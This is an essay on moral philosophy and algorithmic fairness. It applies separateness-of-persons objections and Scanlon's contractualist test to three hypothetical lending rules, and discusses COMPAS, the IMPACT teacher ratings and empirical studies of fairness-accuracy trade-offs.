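Critics who appeal to the separateness of persons may have any of four claims in mind:

- No compensation: a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another.
- No aggregation: we may not add up the claims of different people so that many small ones outweigh a large one.
- Distribution: it matters in itself how well-being is distributed, as well as how much of it there is.
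- Justifiability: a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects.

The no-compensation claim does not entail any of the other claims. A utilitarian can agree that Robinson's relief does nothing for Jones and hold that the relief is important enough to justify Jones's pain. But critics often use the no-compensation claim to support the others, since Jones would have little to complain about if other people's gains made up for his losses.

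Objecting to aggregation across people is independent of caring about distribution. The alpha fairness formula gives more weight to people who have less and then adds everything up, so someone who applied it to well-being would care about distribution and still aggregate. Nozick ruled out balancing one person's life against another's but denied that justice required any particular pattern of distribution.

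Having to justify a principle to each person rules out adding up different people's interests only if the justification must answer each person's objection separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that Scanlon's theory requires this, since people can object only on their own behalf. A utilitarian can meet a looser standard. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that having equal concern for people just means giving equal weight to their interests, so a utilitarian can assure anyone who suffers that their pain counted exactly as much as anyone else's.

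None of these inferences holds in reverse. A planner might refuse to aggregate only because he thinks different people's well-being can't be measured on one scale. He might value equality as a pattern without caring whether he could justify it to anyone. And someone who cares about justifiability might object to inequality only when it gives a particular person a complaint.

Ikeda (2010), in a Japanese paper on Rawls's critique of utilitarianism, argues that Rawls was mainly concerned with justifiability rather than with whether utilitarians support policies that distribute things unfairly. On this reading, Rawls accused utilitarians of treating people as containers for an imaginary manager to fill with satisfaction, whereas ordinary morality treats people as entitled to demand reasons they can accept from their own point of view. Writers on machine learning may instead mean the objection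 about distribution. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that utilitarians look at total utility and not at how individuals share it.

### Parfit on compensation and identity

The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that a benefit normally compensates someone for a burden only if she receives the benefit herself, but he denied that this was a problem for utilitarians. "Later Selves and Moral Principles" (Parfit, 1973) distinguishes between compensating a burden and outweighing it. A benefit morally outweighs a burden if we ought to provide the benefit even though someone will have to bear the burden, and this can be true when the benefit goes to another person. The fact that Jones gets nothing in return therefore does not by itself show that no one may burden Jones for Robinson's sake.

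Parfit also argued against that premise. Suppose we must decide whether to let a child undergo some hardship, either for his own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to someone else. Most people think it matters who benefits, because hardship for the child's own good is at least not unfair. Utilitarians think it makes no difference in itself.

Parfit's argument depended on what makes the child and the adult the same person. On what he called the Simple View, their identity is a deep fact beyond the continuity of their body and mind. On the Complex View, it consists only in this continuity, and some of the links between the stages of a life come in degrees. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined people whose bodies last for ever but whose memories and characters slowly change, so that after perhaps 500 years no direct links to their earlier selves remain. If one of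 them mentioned having once explored the Himalayas, his listeners could not assume that he remembered it or was anything like the man who went.

If the Complex View is right, the unity of a life is less deep than most people believe, and so is the boundary between one life and another. Parfit compared this boundary to the borders between countries rather than the lines between squares on a chessboard. Someone who sees it this way may think it matters less whether the person who bears a burden also gets the benefit. So utilitarians may simply think that each person is less of a unit than Rawls assumed, and need not picture humanity as one enormous person.

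The Complex View could also lead in the opposite direction, towards applying principles of fairness within lives as well as between them. If the child and the adult are a little like two different people, perhaps it is unfair to burden the child for the adult's benefit. Parfit saw this possibility and suggested that the Complex View did more to weaken these principles than to extend them, but he defended this only briefly. Shoemaker (2002), in *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles*, assessed Parfit's reply using a moderate version of the Complex View, on which psychological connections can hold to some degree between distinct people as well as within one person.

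Parfit's argument also assumes that a less deep fact is a less important one, which a follower of Rawls can deny. Someone refused a loan they would have repaid goes without it, whatever the truth about personal identity. But Parfit's distinction between compensating and outweighing does not depend on the Complex View, and it is enough to show that utilitarianism is not refuted by the fact that one person's gain does not compensate another person for a loss.

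### Aggregation, distribution and respect

Nozick implied that anyone who talks of an overall social good must be imagining a being that enjoys it. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) calls this a "silly idea" that no one needs. Most people believe that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one to, and worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one to suffer a similar one. They can use such beliefs to weigh gains against losses without imagining a giant person who experiences them all.

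In *Two dogmas of deontology*, Norcross (2009) divides the rejection of aggregation into two claims. The first, which he considers untenable, is that we cannot add up different people's well-being to find out which outcome is better. The second is that, even if we can, the sum doesn't determine what we ought to do. He replies that the second claim relies on distinctions whose moral significance almost all consequentialists deny, so it poses no special threat to them. This may reassure consequentialists, but it gives people who find the distinctions plausible no reason to reject them.

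Utilitarians and their critics value different things in a distribution. Rawls points out that, for a utilitarian, no distribution is better in itself than another, except that the more equal one can break a tie between equal totals. Utilitarians often reply that policies favouring the worst off tend to increase total well-being, so concern for equality is a useful guide to maximising the total and no reason to depart from it.

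Brink offers critics more by arguing, in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* (1993), that a version of utilitarianism which gives priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. His later essay makes a similar case for consequentialists who count fair distribution as a good in its own right. Both are good defences of aggregation, but they give the critics who cared about distribution what they wanted by dropping the idea that only the sum of well-being matters.

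In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell responds more directly to the charge that utilitarians treat people as containers, arguing that a utilitarian can value each person separately. *Separateness of Persons* takes up his example of a woman who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. Saving either would produce the same amount of well-being, but she would be wrong to feel indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. She should feel torn, because each person matters for his or her own sake. Whichever one she saves, she has reason to regret the other's death.

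Chappell's answer is about the decision-maker's attitude. A lender that accepted it would regret each of the 73 refusals under Rule 2 but would still make them all. If Rawls was asking what reason anyone could give those 73 people for refusing them, the lender's regret is not such a reason.

### Policies with losers

Almost every policy makes someone worse off, so an objection that ruled out all such policies would be useless. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, quoted in *Separateness of Persons*, point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts that one person may have to be made worse off for another's benefit. Brink notes that Rawls's own theory often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy.

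If everyone who would have done better under another rule had a veto, the lender could not adopt any of the three rules. Under Rule 1, 13 people in B could complain that they would have received and repaid a loan under Rule 3. Under Rule 2, 73 people in A could complain that they would have kept their loans under Rule 1. Under Rule 3, 52 people in B could complain that they would not have defaulted under Rule 1.

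This is a serious problem for the view that benefits to one person can never outweigh a burden on another, but not for justifiability in general, because a policy can be justifiable to someone who loses from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in Scanlon's theory a reasonable person withdraws her objection to a burden if every alternative would impose a greater one on someone else. A rich taxpayer might dislike paying for another person's medicine and still accept that the other person would have a stronger complaint without it.

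### Accuracy and the people it costs

Rawls, Nagel and Nozick were not writing about predictive systems, but their objection can be applied to the lender. A lender that maximises total accuracy reasons much as Rawls's spectator does. It counts every mistake equally, regardless of who suffers from it, and chooses the rule that makes the fewest. Under Rule 1, it refuses everyone in the low band, which includes 60 people who would have repaid and 240 who would have defaulted. It mistakenly refuses the 60 in order to correctly refuse the 240, and the 60 gain nothing from its accuracy about other people.

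| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have repaid but refused | 60 | 133 | 47 |
| Approved but default | 148 | 99 | 200 |
| Worse off than under Rule 1 | | 73 in A who lose a loan they would have repaid | 52 in B who default |
| Better off than under Rule 1 | | 49 in A who escape a default | 13 in B who get a loan and repay it |

The separateness of persons can be used to object to a fairness constraint as well as to accuracy. Under Rule 1, the lender refuses 20 people in B who would have repaid, and they could object to being refused for the sake of its low error count. But Rule 2 does not help these 20 people, and it takes loans away from the 73 in A. The lender can list the roughly 122 applicants who lost the lottery, but it will never learn which of them are among the 73.

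The objection therefore applies to Rule 2 as well, and arguably with more force. A group, like a society, has no life of its own, so there is no one for whom the lower approval rate in A is a sacrifice worth making. A utilitarian who took loans away from the 73 would do so because other people gained more, whereas a regulator who values equal rates for their own sake accepts the same losses to make two percentages match. The 49 people who avoid a default do benefit, but only incidentally, since a lender that wanted to comply with the fewest errors would choose Rule 2 even if defaulting did borrowers no harm.

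The regulator has a better reply if the constraint responds to something individuals can object to. Under Rule 1, a person in B who would repay has a 22% chance of refusal, compared with 8% for such a person in A. If this difference gives each person in B who would repay a complaint, the regulator is concerned with people after all. She would still have to explain why the right response to their complaint is to refuse more people in A.

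### Telling the three rules apart

The principle that gains to some people do not make up for losses to others cannot distinguish between the rules, because each rule leaves some people worse off than they would be under another.

A ban on aggregation removes the usual arguments for choosing between the rules. The lender can no longer defend Rule 1 by saying that it makes the fewest errors, or prefer Rule 2 to Rule 3 because it adds 24 errors instead of 39. But the ban does not rank the rules, so the lender would need another method for that, such as comparing individuals' claims one at a time.

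Distribution can rank the rules, but the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose all applicants start out equally well off and each borrower who defaults loses 1 unit, so defaulters end up worst off. If their losses get no extra weight, the order is Rule 1, Rule 2, Rule 3. If their losses count double, the sums are the same as when each defaulter loses 2 units, so Rule 2 moves ahead of Rule 1 and Rule 3 stays last. Rule 2 ranks first in this case only because it leads to fewer defaults. Approving only the high band would do better still, although it would widen the gap between the groups. If the distribution that matters is instead the gap in true positive rates, Rules 2 and 3 are equally good because both close it.

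Justifiability does distinguish between the rules, because the lender would have to give people different reasons under each. Under Rule 1, it can tell a woman in the low band that four out of five people with her score default, and that it would refuse anyone with that score. Under Rule 3, it can tell a borrower in B who has defaulted that it lent to people with low scores so that people in B who would repay were no more likely to be refused than people in A who would repay. She may not think this was worth her default, but the lender can point out that 13 people got loans they repaid. Under Rule 2, it has to tell a woman in A that her score was good enough, that it would have approved her if she had belonged to B, and that refusing her did not enable anyone in B to get a loan.

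She can also object to how the lender chose her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for contractualists, people may reject a principle because of how it imposes a burden, for example by race, even if a random draw would have imposed the same burden on someone. Rule 2 chooses at random, but only from people in A. Under Rule 1, no one loses a loan because of her group, though someone in B's low band may doubt that the score is fair.

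To rank the rules on this basis, the lender would need a standard for when a reason is good enough. Hare's standard is too loose to help, because a utilitarian who had weighed everyone's interests equally could tell each of the 73 people that he had counted their losses and that other people's gains were larger.

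## Scanlon's test of what no one could reasonably reject

Under Rule 2, the lender needs a reason good enough for the woman in group A whom it refuses. Scanlon proposed a standard for such reasons in his article "Contractualism and Utilitarianism" (1982). On his account, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". His book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) uses almost the same formula, with "principles" in place of "rules".

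Scanlon thinks that people who care about morality want to be able to justify their actions to others on grounds that others could not reasonably reject. People's actual agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a justification. Politika's *Rightness as Justifiability*, an introduction to his theory, gives the example of someone who exploits another person's low self-esteem to make her accept mistreatment, which her consent does not justify. And if someone rejects a principle out of pure selfishness, that does not show the principle is flawed.

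### The parts of the formula

Scanlon judges a single act by the principles that would permit or forbid it. A lender that refuses one applicant therefore has to defend a general policy, such as refusing everyone whose chance of repaying is below 50%, and consider what would follow if lenders could generally act on it.

Agreement is informed if it does not rest on false beliefs about a principle's consequences, even ones a person could sensibly hold. It is unforced if nobody accepts the principle because of threats or a weak bargaining position. If a borrower signs a harsh contract because she can't wait for a better offer, her agreement does not show that the contract is justifiable to her.

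Whether it is reasonable to reject a principle depends on the aim of finding principles that everyone who shares that aim could accept. Because of this aim, a reasonable person withdraws her objection when every alternative would burden someone else more.

Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could reasonably accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. They might willingly bear severe hardship under a principle for what they see as the greater good, even though no one would suffer as much under some other principle. They could reasonably accept the hardship, but they could also reasonably refuse it, and that is enough to put the principle in doubt. Some of the 73 people who lose a good loan under Rule 2 might gladly give it up for the sake of equal rates, but their willingness would not justify taking loans away from the rest.

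### Which objections count

Politika explains that an objection has to be personal, individual and generic.

Personal objections concern only what a principle does to people. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) gives natural beauty and cultural goods as examples of values that people may not appeal to directly. Total accuracy and equality between two percentages seem to be impersonal values too. If so, a regulator can't reject Rule 1 merely because the true positive rates differ, and a lender can't reject Rule 2 merely because it leads to more errors. Each has to point to someone who is worse off because of the gap or the errors.

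An individual objection is one that a single person could make on her own behalf. The 73 people in A can't combine their losses into one large complaint, and each person's complaint is as strong as it would be if she alone had lost. Group B also seems unable to object as a group, though a member of B might object to how the lender treats her as a member.

Generic objections are those that anyone in the same position would have. Principles have to cover many cases, so the relevant objections come from a position, such as that of a person with a low score who would repay, rather than from one applicant's unusual tastes.

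Scanlon thinks well-being still matters because a person could reasonably reject any way of arguing that gave her well-being no weight, not because the world is better for having more of it. He adds that other people have to consider only her legitimate interests, which probably don't include everything she could rationally want.

Parfit later proposed dropping the requirements that objections be personal and individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people could then object that a principle fails to maximise everyone's well-being, and Parfit argued that contractualists would end up with the same principles as rule consequentialists. Scanlon's theory is therefore a rival to utilitarianism largely because of these two requirements.

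### Applying the test to the three lending rules

The test has five steps:

1. State the principle and the realistic alternatives to it.
2. Work out which positions people would occupy under each of them.
3. For each position, find the objection that a person in it could make on her own behalf.
4. Check which alternative would remove her burden and what that alternative would do to other people.
5. Compare the objections one at a time. If the strongest objection to the principle is stronger than the strongest objection to some alternative, someone can reasonably reject the principle.

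Politika illustrates the comparison with two accident victims, Peter and James, who both want the rescuers to treat them first. Peter's injuries are more serious, so he can reasonably reject a principle that puts James first, while James can't reasonably reject one that gives priority to the more urgent case.

Scanlon did not discuss lending rules, but the same steps apply to them. These are the main objections when the lender judges each rule by what actually happens to people, and not by their prospects beforehand:

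| Rule | Who objects | Her burden | What would spare her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Someone in B's low band who would repay | No loan | Rule 3, for 13 of the 20 people in this position |
| Rule 1 | Someone in A's middle band who defaults | A default | Rule 2, for 49 of the 80 people in this position |
| Rule 2 | Someone in A's middle band who would repay but loses the lottery | No loan | Rule 1 or Rule 3 |
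| Rule 3 | Someone in B's low band who defaults | A default | Rule 1 or Rule 2 |
| Rule 3 | Someone in A's low band who would repay | No loan, and no place in B's lottery | None of the three rules |

Suppose that missing a good loan is exactly as bad as defaulting. A contractualist then can't choose between the rules by the size of the losses, and has to look at how the burdens come about.

The woman in A who loses a good loan under Rule 2 has an especially strong objection, because the lender refuses her on account of her group and she can do nothing about it. The man in A who defaults under Rule 1 could have protected himself by declining the loan, provided the lender told him that four in ten people with his score default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that taking a risk can change what other people owe someone if he is responsible for taking it. Refusing the woman also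 helps no one in B. She can therefore reasonably reject Rule 2 in favour of Rule 1.

A member of B might reply that being more likely to miss a good loan than similar people in A is itself a burden. Contractualists can take such complaints seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that stays healthy as long as nine people in ten keep off it. If only a privileged racial minority may walk on it, everyone else can object to the disrespect, even if the rule they prefer would keep everybody off. Under Rule 1, however, the lender gives no one an exemption because of their group, so the comparison works only if something else is disrespectful, such as relying on biased records.

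The choice between Rule 1 and Rule 3 is harder. A woman in B's low band who would repay can say that Rule 1 denies her a loan through no choice of her own. A man in B who defaults under Rule 3 can say that the lender knew four out of five people like him would default. His objection is strong if the lender kept this from him, and weaker if he knew the odds and applied anyway. Shareholders may also object to the lender's extra losses, but if there are many shareholders, each loses only a little, and they can't add their losses together.

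The 40 people in A's low band who would repay can object to Rule 3 because the lender shuts them out of a lottery that is open to people in B with the same score. The lender can't solve this by letting A's low band into the lottery. About 26 of the 40 would then get loans and repay them, which would raise A's true positive rate to about 97% and reopen the gap between the groups.

So neither Rule 1 nor Rule 3 clearly fails. Scanlon expects that different sets of principles will often pass his test. If people need a shared rule and several would be acceptable, he thinks convention has to settle on one, and ignoring the chosen rule is then wrong. By the same reasoning, if no one could reasonably reject either rule, a regulator could choose Rule 3, and a lender that stuck to Rule 1 would be acting wrongly.

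If defaulting on a loan is much worse for an applicant than being refused one, defaulters have the strongest objection to any rule that permits lending. A contractualist who considered only actual outcomes might then have to forbid all loans, which is a reason to consider people's prospects as well.

### The perfect predictor

Demographic parity seems most attractive when injustice has caused the differences between groups. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) use an imaginary case to reject the view that demographic parity is required whenever groups have the same innate potential but unjust circumstances have made them unequal.

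A severe congenital disorder causes great pain and drastically shortens life. The risk is the same for everyone unless the mother breathes in certain pollutants during pregnancy, which raises it. Discrimination keeps many mothers in the green group poor, so they are more likely than mothers in the orange group to live near chemical factories. More green children have the disorder as a result. An expensive therapy during pregnancy cures it but leaves the child with migraines about once a month. A predictor identifies with perfect accuracy which fetuses will develop the disorder.

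If doctors follow the predictor, green patients get the therapy more often than orange patients, which violates demographic parity. Hertweck and colleagues argue that no individual has a claim against this. Everyone with the disorder gets a cure that is worth its side effects, and everyone else avoids the side effects. No one has any reason to prefer a different decision, so there is not even a weak claim for stronger claims to defeat.

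Demographic parity would require at least one wrong decision. Either a child with the disorder would go without the cure or a healthy child would get migraines with no benefit. The child harmed by that decision would have a claim against parity, and no one would have a claim in its favour. Green mothers still have a serious complaint about discrimination and pollution, but their complaint is against the people responsible, and giving some patients the wrong treatment would not address it.

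Utilitarians would also follow the predictor, because wrong decisions lower total well-being. But Hertweck and colleagues call their argument contractualist. They consider the patients one at a time and find that the accurate decision is best for each, so they do not need to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The argument therefore avoids the objection about the separateness of persons.

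Little of this argument holds when predictions are imperfect. Suppose first that the lender predicted perfectly and approved exactly the people who would repay. The lender would violate demographic parity, but no applicant would have a complaint, as long as defaulting leaves a borrower worse off than being refused. Perfect prediction satisfies equal true positive rates and equalized odds, however, so the argument doesn't count against those constraints.

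With its actual scores, the lender makes 208 errors under Rule 1, and each affects someone who would have been better off with a different decision. Some of these people would do better under a constraint, including the 13 in B who would get and repay loans under Rule 3. A contractualist then has to compare conflicting complaints, which is unnecessary in the case of the congenital disorder.

Hertweck and colleagues concede that perfect prediction may be impossible, but point out that one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. They are right, but this counterexample refutes only the claim that injustice of this kind always requires demographic parity. In another imaginary case, in which drones search for flood victims and predictions are imperfect, they support at least some movement towards demographic parity.

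The argument also requires that accurate decisions be good for the people they concern. A defendant who would reoffend usually wants to go free, so he has some claim against a perfect predictor that keeps him in jail. Hertweck and colleagues observe that apparent benefits can be harmful: a student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a parolee who reoffends may return to prison with a worse record. But many defendants would still prefer to take that chance. The claims of potential victims may outweigh theirs, but the perfect predictor was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

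### The Reasonable Endorsement Test

In *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) apply a similar test to systems that schools and courts have used. Under their Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. They draw on Kant, Rawls and Parfit as well as Scanlon. Unlike Scanlon, who requires people to object on their own behalf, they allow people to assess a principle as a fair term of social cooperation even if it does not affect their own interests.

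Four factors determine whether people can endorse a system: its reliability, their responsibility for what it measures, the stakes, and the relative burden it places on different people. Rubel and colleagues illustrate these factors with IMPACT, a system that the public schools in Washington, DC, used to rate teachers. The schools fired teachers with roughly the lowest 2% of scores in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. Much of the score came from a "value-added" model, which tries to isolate each teacher's contribution to her students' results on annual tests.

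These models are not very reliable. Rubel and colleagues cite the American Statistical Association, which noted that most studies attribute only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers, and that large standard errors make teacher rankings unstable. One fourth-grade teacher did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example to others, but her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average.

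Teachers were also not responsible for much of what affected their scores. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of students came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the wealthiest. Rubel and colleagues compare a teacher who scores badly because she assigned unsuitable work with one who scores badly because her classroom has no air conditioning. Teachers could endorse a system that held them responsible for their assignments, but not one that held them responsible for the air conditioning.

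A low score could end a teacher's career. If the schools had shared the scores privately with each teacher and used them only as feedback, teachers might have endorsed the system despite its flaws.

IMPACT may also have placed a greater burden on teachers from minority groups, who tended to work in the poorest wards, where fewer teachers received high ratings. Rubel and colleagues hold that a relative burden matters if it is arbitrary, reflects a distinction that is morally unjustifiable for some other reason, or adds to a group's existing disadvantage.

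A group-fairness constraint would address only the relative burden. The schools could have fired the same share of teachers in every ward and still fired good ones because of unreliable scores. Rubel and colleagues point out that IMPACT's errors may have fallen evenly on all teachers, which would not have made the system acceptable to the people it misjudged.

They reach a similar verdict on the use of COMPAS in sentencing a Wisconsin man named Loomis. The tool is moderately reliable, with an accuracy of about 68% according to researchers associated with Northpointe, its developer. But its questionnaire covers things defendants aren't responsible for, such as how old they were when their parents separated. The stakes in sentencing are also much higher than in the uses Northpointe designed the tool for, such as deciding how closely to supervise an offender, and the company warned against using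 it for sentencing.

To show that relative burden matters separately from the other factors, Rubel and colleagues imagine a tool, SIMPLE COMPAS, that labels 200 of 300 Black defendants and 50 of 150 white defendants high risk. In both groups, 80% of the high-risk defendants and 20% of the low-risk defendants reoffend, so a label means the same thing for both groups. But 40 of the Black defendants (13%) are labeled high risk and do not reoffend, compared with 10 of the white defendants (7%). The groups use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police stop and search Black people more often, so more of them face drug charges.

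A second imaginary tool, EVEN COMPAS, operates in a place where the police do not discriminate. It misclassifies everyone as often as SIMPLE COMPAS misclassifies Black defendants. This makes it worse for white defendants and no better for Black defendants. Rubel and colleagues nevertheless think SIMPLE COMPAS is objectionable and EVEN COMPAS might not be, and they attribute the difference to relative burden.

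The two tools differ in how the police behave as well as in who bears the errors, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of relative burden. A Black defendant can object to SIMPLE COMPAS because the police were more likely to search him on account of his race, and this objection does not depend on how often the tool misjudges white defendants. A comparison that isolated relative burden would leave the police as they are and misclassify more white defendants until the error rates matched. It is far from clear that this would answer the Black defendant's objection, yet it is close to what the lender does under Rule 2.

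The burden that Rubel and colleagues find in COMPAS did not fall on Loomis, so he had no complaint of this kind. The tool still fails their test because some other defendants could not reasonably endorse it. A system that passed on all four factors could still be impermissible, since people might object to something else, such as the secrecy of its method.

### Whether "reasonable" assumes the answer

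Suppose someone rejects Rule 2 on the grounds that it is wrong to refuse people a loan because of their group. If this objection is reasonable, contractualists have to know what is wrong before they can apply the test, which makes the test unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection about fairness. If people can reject a principle because it treats them unfairly, judgements about fairness alone seem to determine what is wrong.

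Contractualists reply that "because it is wrong" is not an admissible objection. Unlike pain or the loss of a loan, wrongness doesn't happen to a person, and contractualists decide what is wrong only after comparing everyone's objections. For the same reason, Politika explains, people may not use their moral beliefs as objections. Rubel and colleagues similarly leave fairness out of their four factors because they regard it as the conclusion of the argument.

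The reply works well when people object to the size of a burden. We can decide that the rescuers should treat Peter before James by knowing whose injuries are worse, without first knowing which principle is right. The reply works less well when people object to how a principle treats them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who suffers under a racist principle can object that it gives weight to an inappropriate distinction, without first claiming that the principle is unfair overall. A woman in A's low band could say the same about Rule 3. But a supporter of the rule might answer that considering group membership is appropriate when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Comparing the sizes of people's losses won't settle this disagreement.

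Scanlon accepted in 1982 that working out which of a person's interests are legitimate takes moral argument. In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), he still considers it a strength of his theory that it explains wrongness by people's reasons for rejecting principles. But he says its main problems concern how much moral content these reasons already have, and that he continues to struggle with this.

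The objection therefore limits the test but does not make it useless. Contractualists can refuse to count total accuracy or equal percentages as objections without first deciding whether a constraint is right. But to decide whether a lender disrespects people by considering their group, they need a view about when doing so is appropriate, and the test does not provide one.

Anyone who wants software to apply the test must also supply these judgements. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) propose a formal method in which each reason belongs to one person and has a weight. The software compares individual weights and never adds them up. In their example, a household assistant must decide whether to tell one person in the home that another has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the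 other person's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. The researchers acknowledge that their account of how these weights relate to reasonable rejection is only informal, and that people could manipulate the result by misreporting how much they care.

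## Costs in accuracy, and constraints that help no one

If a constraint lowers accuracy by two percentage points, a contractualist has to ask who bears the extra mistakes and who benefits. Sometimes a constraint doesn't lower accuracy, because the system was making avoidable mistakes or because one group's gains match another's losses. Sometimes it harms some people and helps no one. When it harms some people and helps others, someone has to decide whether the help justifies the harm.

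### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, asked how far a designer can pursue both fairness and accuracy with the information available. They define a group's error under an algorithm a as the average loss from its decisions about that group:

e_g(a) = E[loss(decision, true outcome) | group g]

The loss can be 1 for every mistake, or larger for some mistakes than for others. One algorithm is more accurate than another if its error is lower for both groups, and fairer if the gap between the two groups' errors is smaller. It dominates the other if neither group's error nor the gap is larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of algorithms that no other algorithm dominates.

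If a system is not on the frontier, its designer can reduce errors, the gap between groups or both without making anything else worse. Once it is on the frontier, the designer's choices depend on the inputs. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that is best for it. For example, frequent changes of address might mean new jobs among richer borrowers and evictions among poorer ones, so a lender that interprets them the same way for everyone serves one group well and the other badly. Inputs are group-skewed if one group has a lower error than the other even under the algorithm that is best for the other. This can happen when the records describe one group more precisely.

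With group-balanced inputs, moving along the frontier lowers one group's error and raises the other's, so raising both errors to narrow the gap between them is a mistake, however much one cares about fairness. With group-skewed inputs, the frontier also includes a section where both errors rise as the gap shrinks.

Liang and colleagues give an example that works well as a medical test, although they do not describe it as one. Half of the patients in each group have a disease. The test is wrong for a quarter of Red patients and a third of Blue patients. Suppose a hospital knows only the test result, and let p be the difference between the share of people with a positive result whom it treats and the share of people with a negative result whom it treats. The errors are then

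Red: 1/2 − p/4

Blue: 1/2 − p/6

The gap is p/12, so it closes only when p = 0. In that case the hospital ignores the test and gets half of its decisions wrong in both groups.

If the hospital also knows each patient's group, it can keep following the test for Blue patients and make deliberate mistakes about Red patients until the error rate is one third in both groups. This is less wasteful than ignoring the test, but it still helps no Blue patient. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when an algorithm can use group membership, the worse-served group already has its lowest possible error at every point on the frontier, so the gap can be narrowed only by adding errors to the better-served group.

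The lender in the running example is in a similar position. Rule 1 already makes as few errors in each group as the scores allow, 20% in A and 24% in B, so any constraint that changes its decisions adds errors in at least one group. Rule 3 can still help people in B who would repay, because it trades one kind of error for another. Whether a constraint helps anyone therefore depends on which errors matter to the people it affects, and the total number of errors doesn't show this.

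### What constraints have cost

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) produced one of the best-known estimates of the cost in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. They trained a model, without using race, to predict whether police would arrest a defendant for a violent crime within two years. They then looked for the thresholds that would detain 30% of defendants and prevent as much violent crime as possible while satisfying a fairness constraint.

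Without any constraint, the best rule was a single threshold for everyone. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Each constraint narrowed a gap of this kind at a price:

| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
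|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Here a "low-risk" defendant is one whom the unconstrained rule would have released. Since the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk defendant in jail takes the place of a higher-risk defendant, who goes free. The constrained rule harms the low-risk people it jails and the victims of the additional crimes. It benefits the higher-risk defendants it releases, some of whom would have harmed no one.

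*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports a very different result from four settings where an organisation has to choose whom to help. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health services to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. Housing inspectors in San José had too few staff to visit every building each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, and a crowdfunding site for schools might have been able to advise 1,000 projects at risk of failing.

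The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected people or projects that turned out to need help. Initially, the true positive rate in the Kansas data was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in the student data reached 250%. They used past data to set a separate threshold for each group, to equalize the true positive rates while keeping the list the same length, and then tested the thresholds on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

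Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this is because the lists were short. Only people with high scores made it onto them, and many of those just below the threshold needed help too, so swapping a few people reduced accuracy very little. They expect larger losses when a programme selects more people or when its data are much less predictive for one group. The comparison with Broward County fits this explanation, since the court in that study detained 30% of defendants and the ministry selected about 3% of students. But the two studies also differ in many other ways.

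A constraint that doesn't reduce accuracy can still leave some people worse off. The Kansas list has 500 places whatever the thresholds are, so for each person the county adds, someone else loses a place. If everyone on the list benefits equally, a utilitarian has no objection to the exchange. The person who loses his place has a complaint, but someone with the same need would have had an equally strong one under the old list. The new thresholds should be fairly easy to justify to him, particularly if the old list had missed people in the other group far more often.

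More recent estimates vary widely, even for the same data. *Adult* is a standard dataset of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that halving the departure from demographic parity on *Adult* reduced accuracy by only 2%. On the COMPAS data, some settings removed up to a third of the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy, while other improvements in fairness reduced accuracy by nearly 33%. But *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes a method that came within 0.003 of the most accurate alternative on COMPAS and tied for the smallest gap in equalized odds.

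These studies use different methods and measures of fairness, so a large measured loss of accuracy may reflect the method as much as the constraint. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, start from an existing model, find the best combination of error rates that the constraints allow, and change as few of the model's decisions as possible to reach it. On COMPAS and an income dataset, they approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. This result depends on approximation, because exact versions of these criteria conflict when base rates differ.

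Improving the predictions may do more for fairness than adjusting the decisions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports experiments on four data sets, including COMPAS and *Adult*, in which greater accuracy reduced total unfairness across several measures. Existing fairness interventions only moved unfairness from one measure to another.

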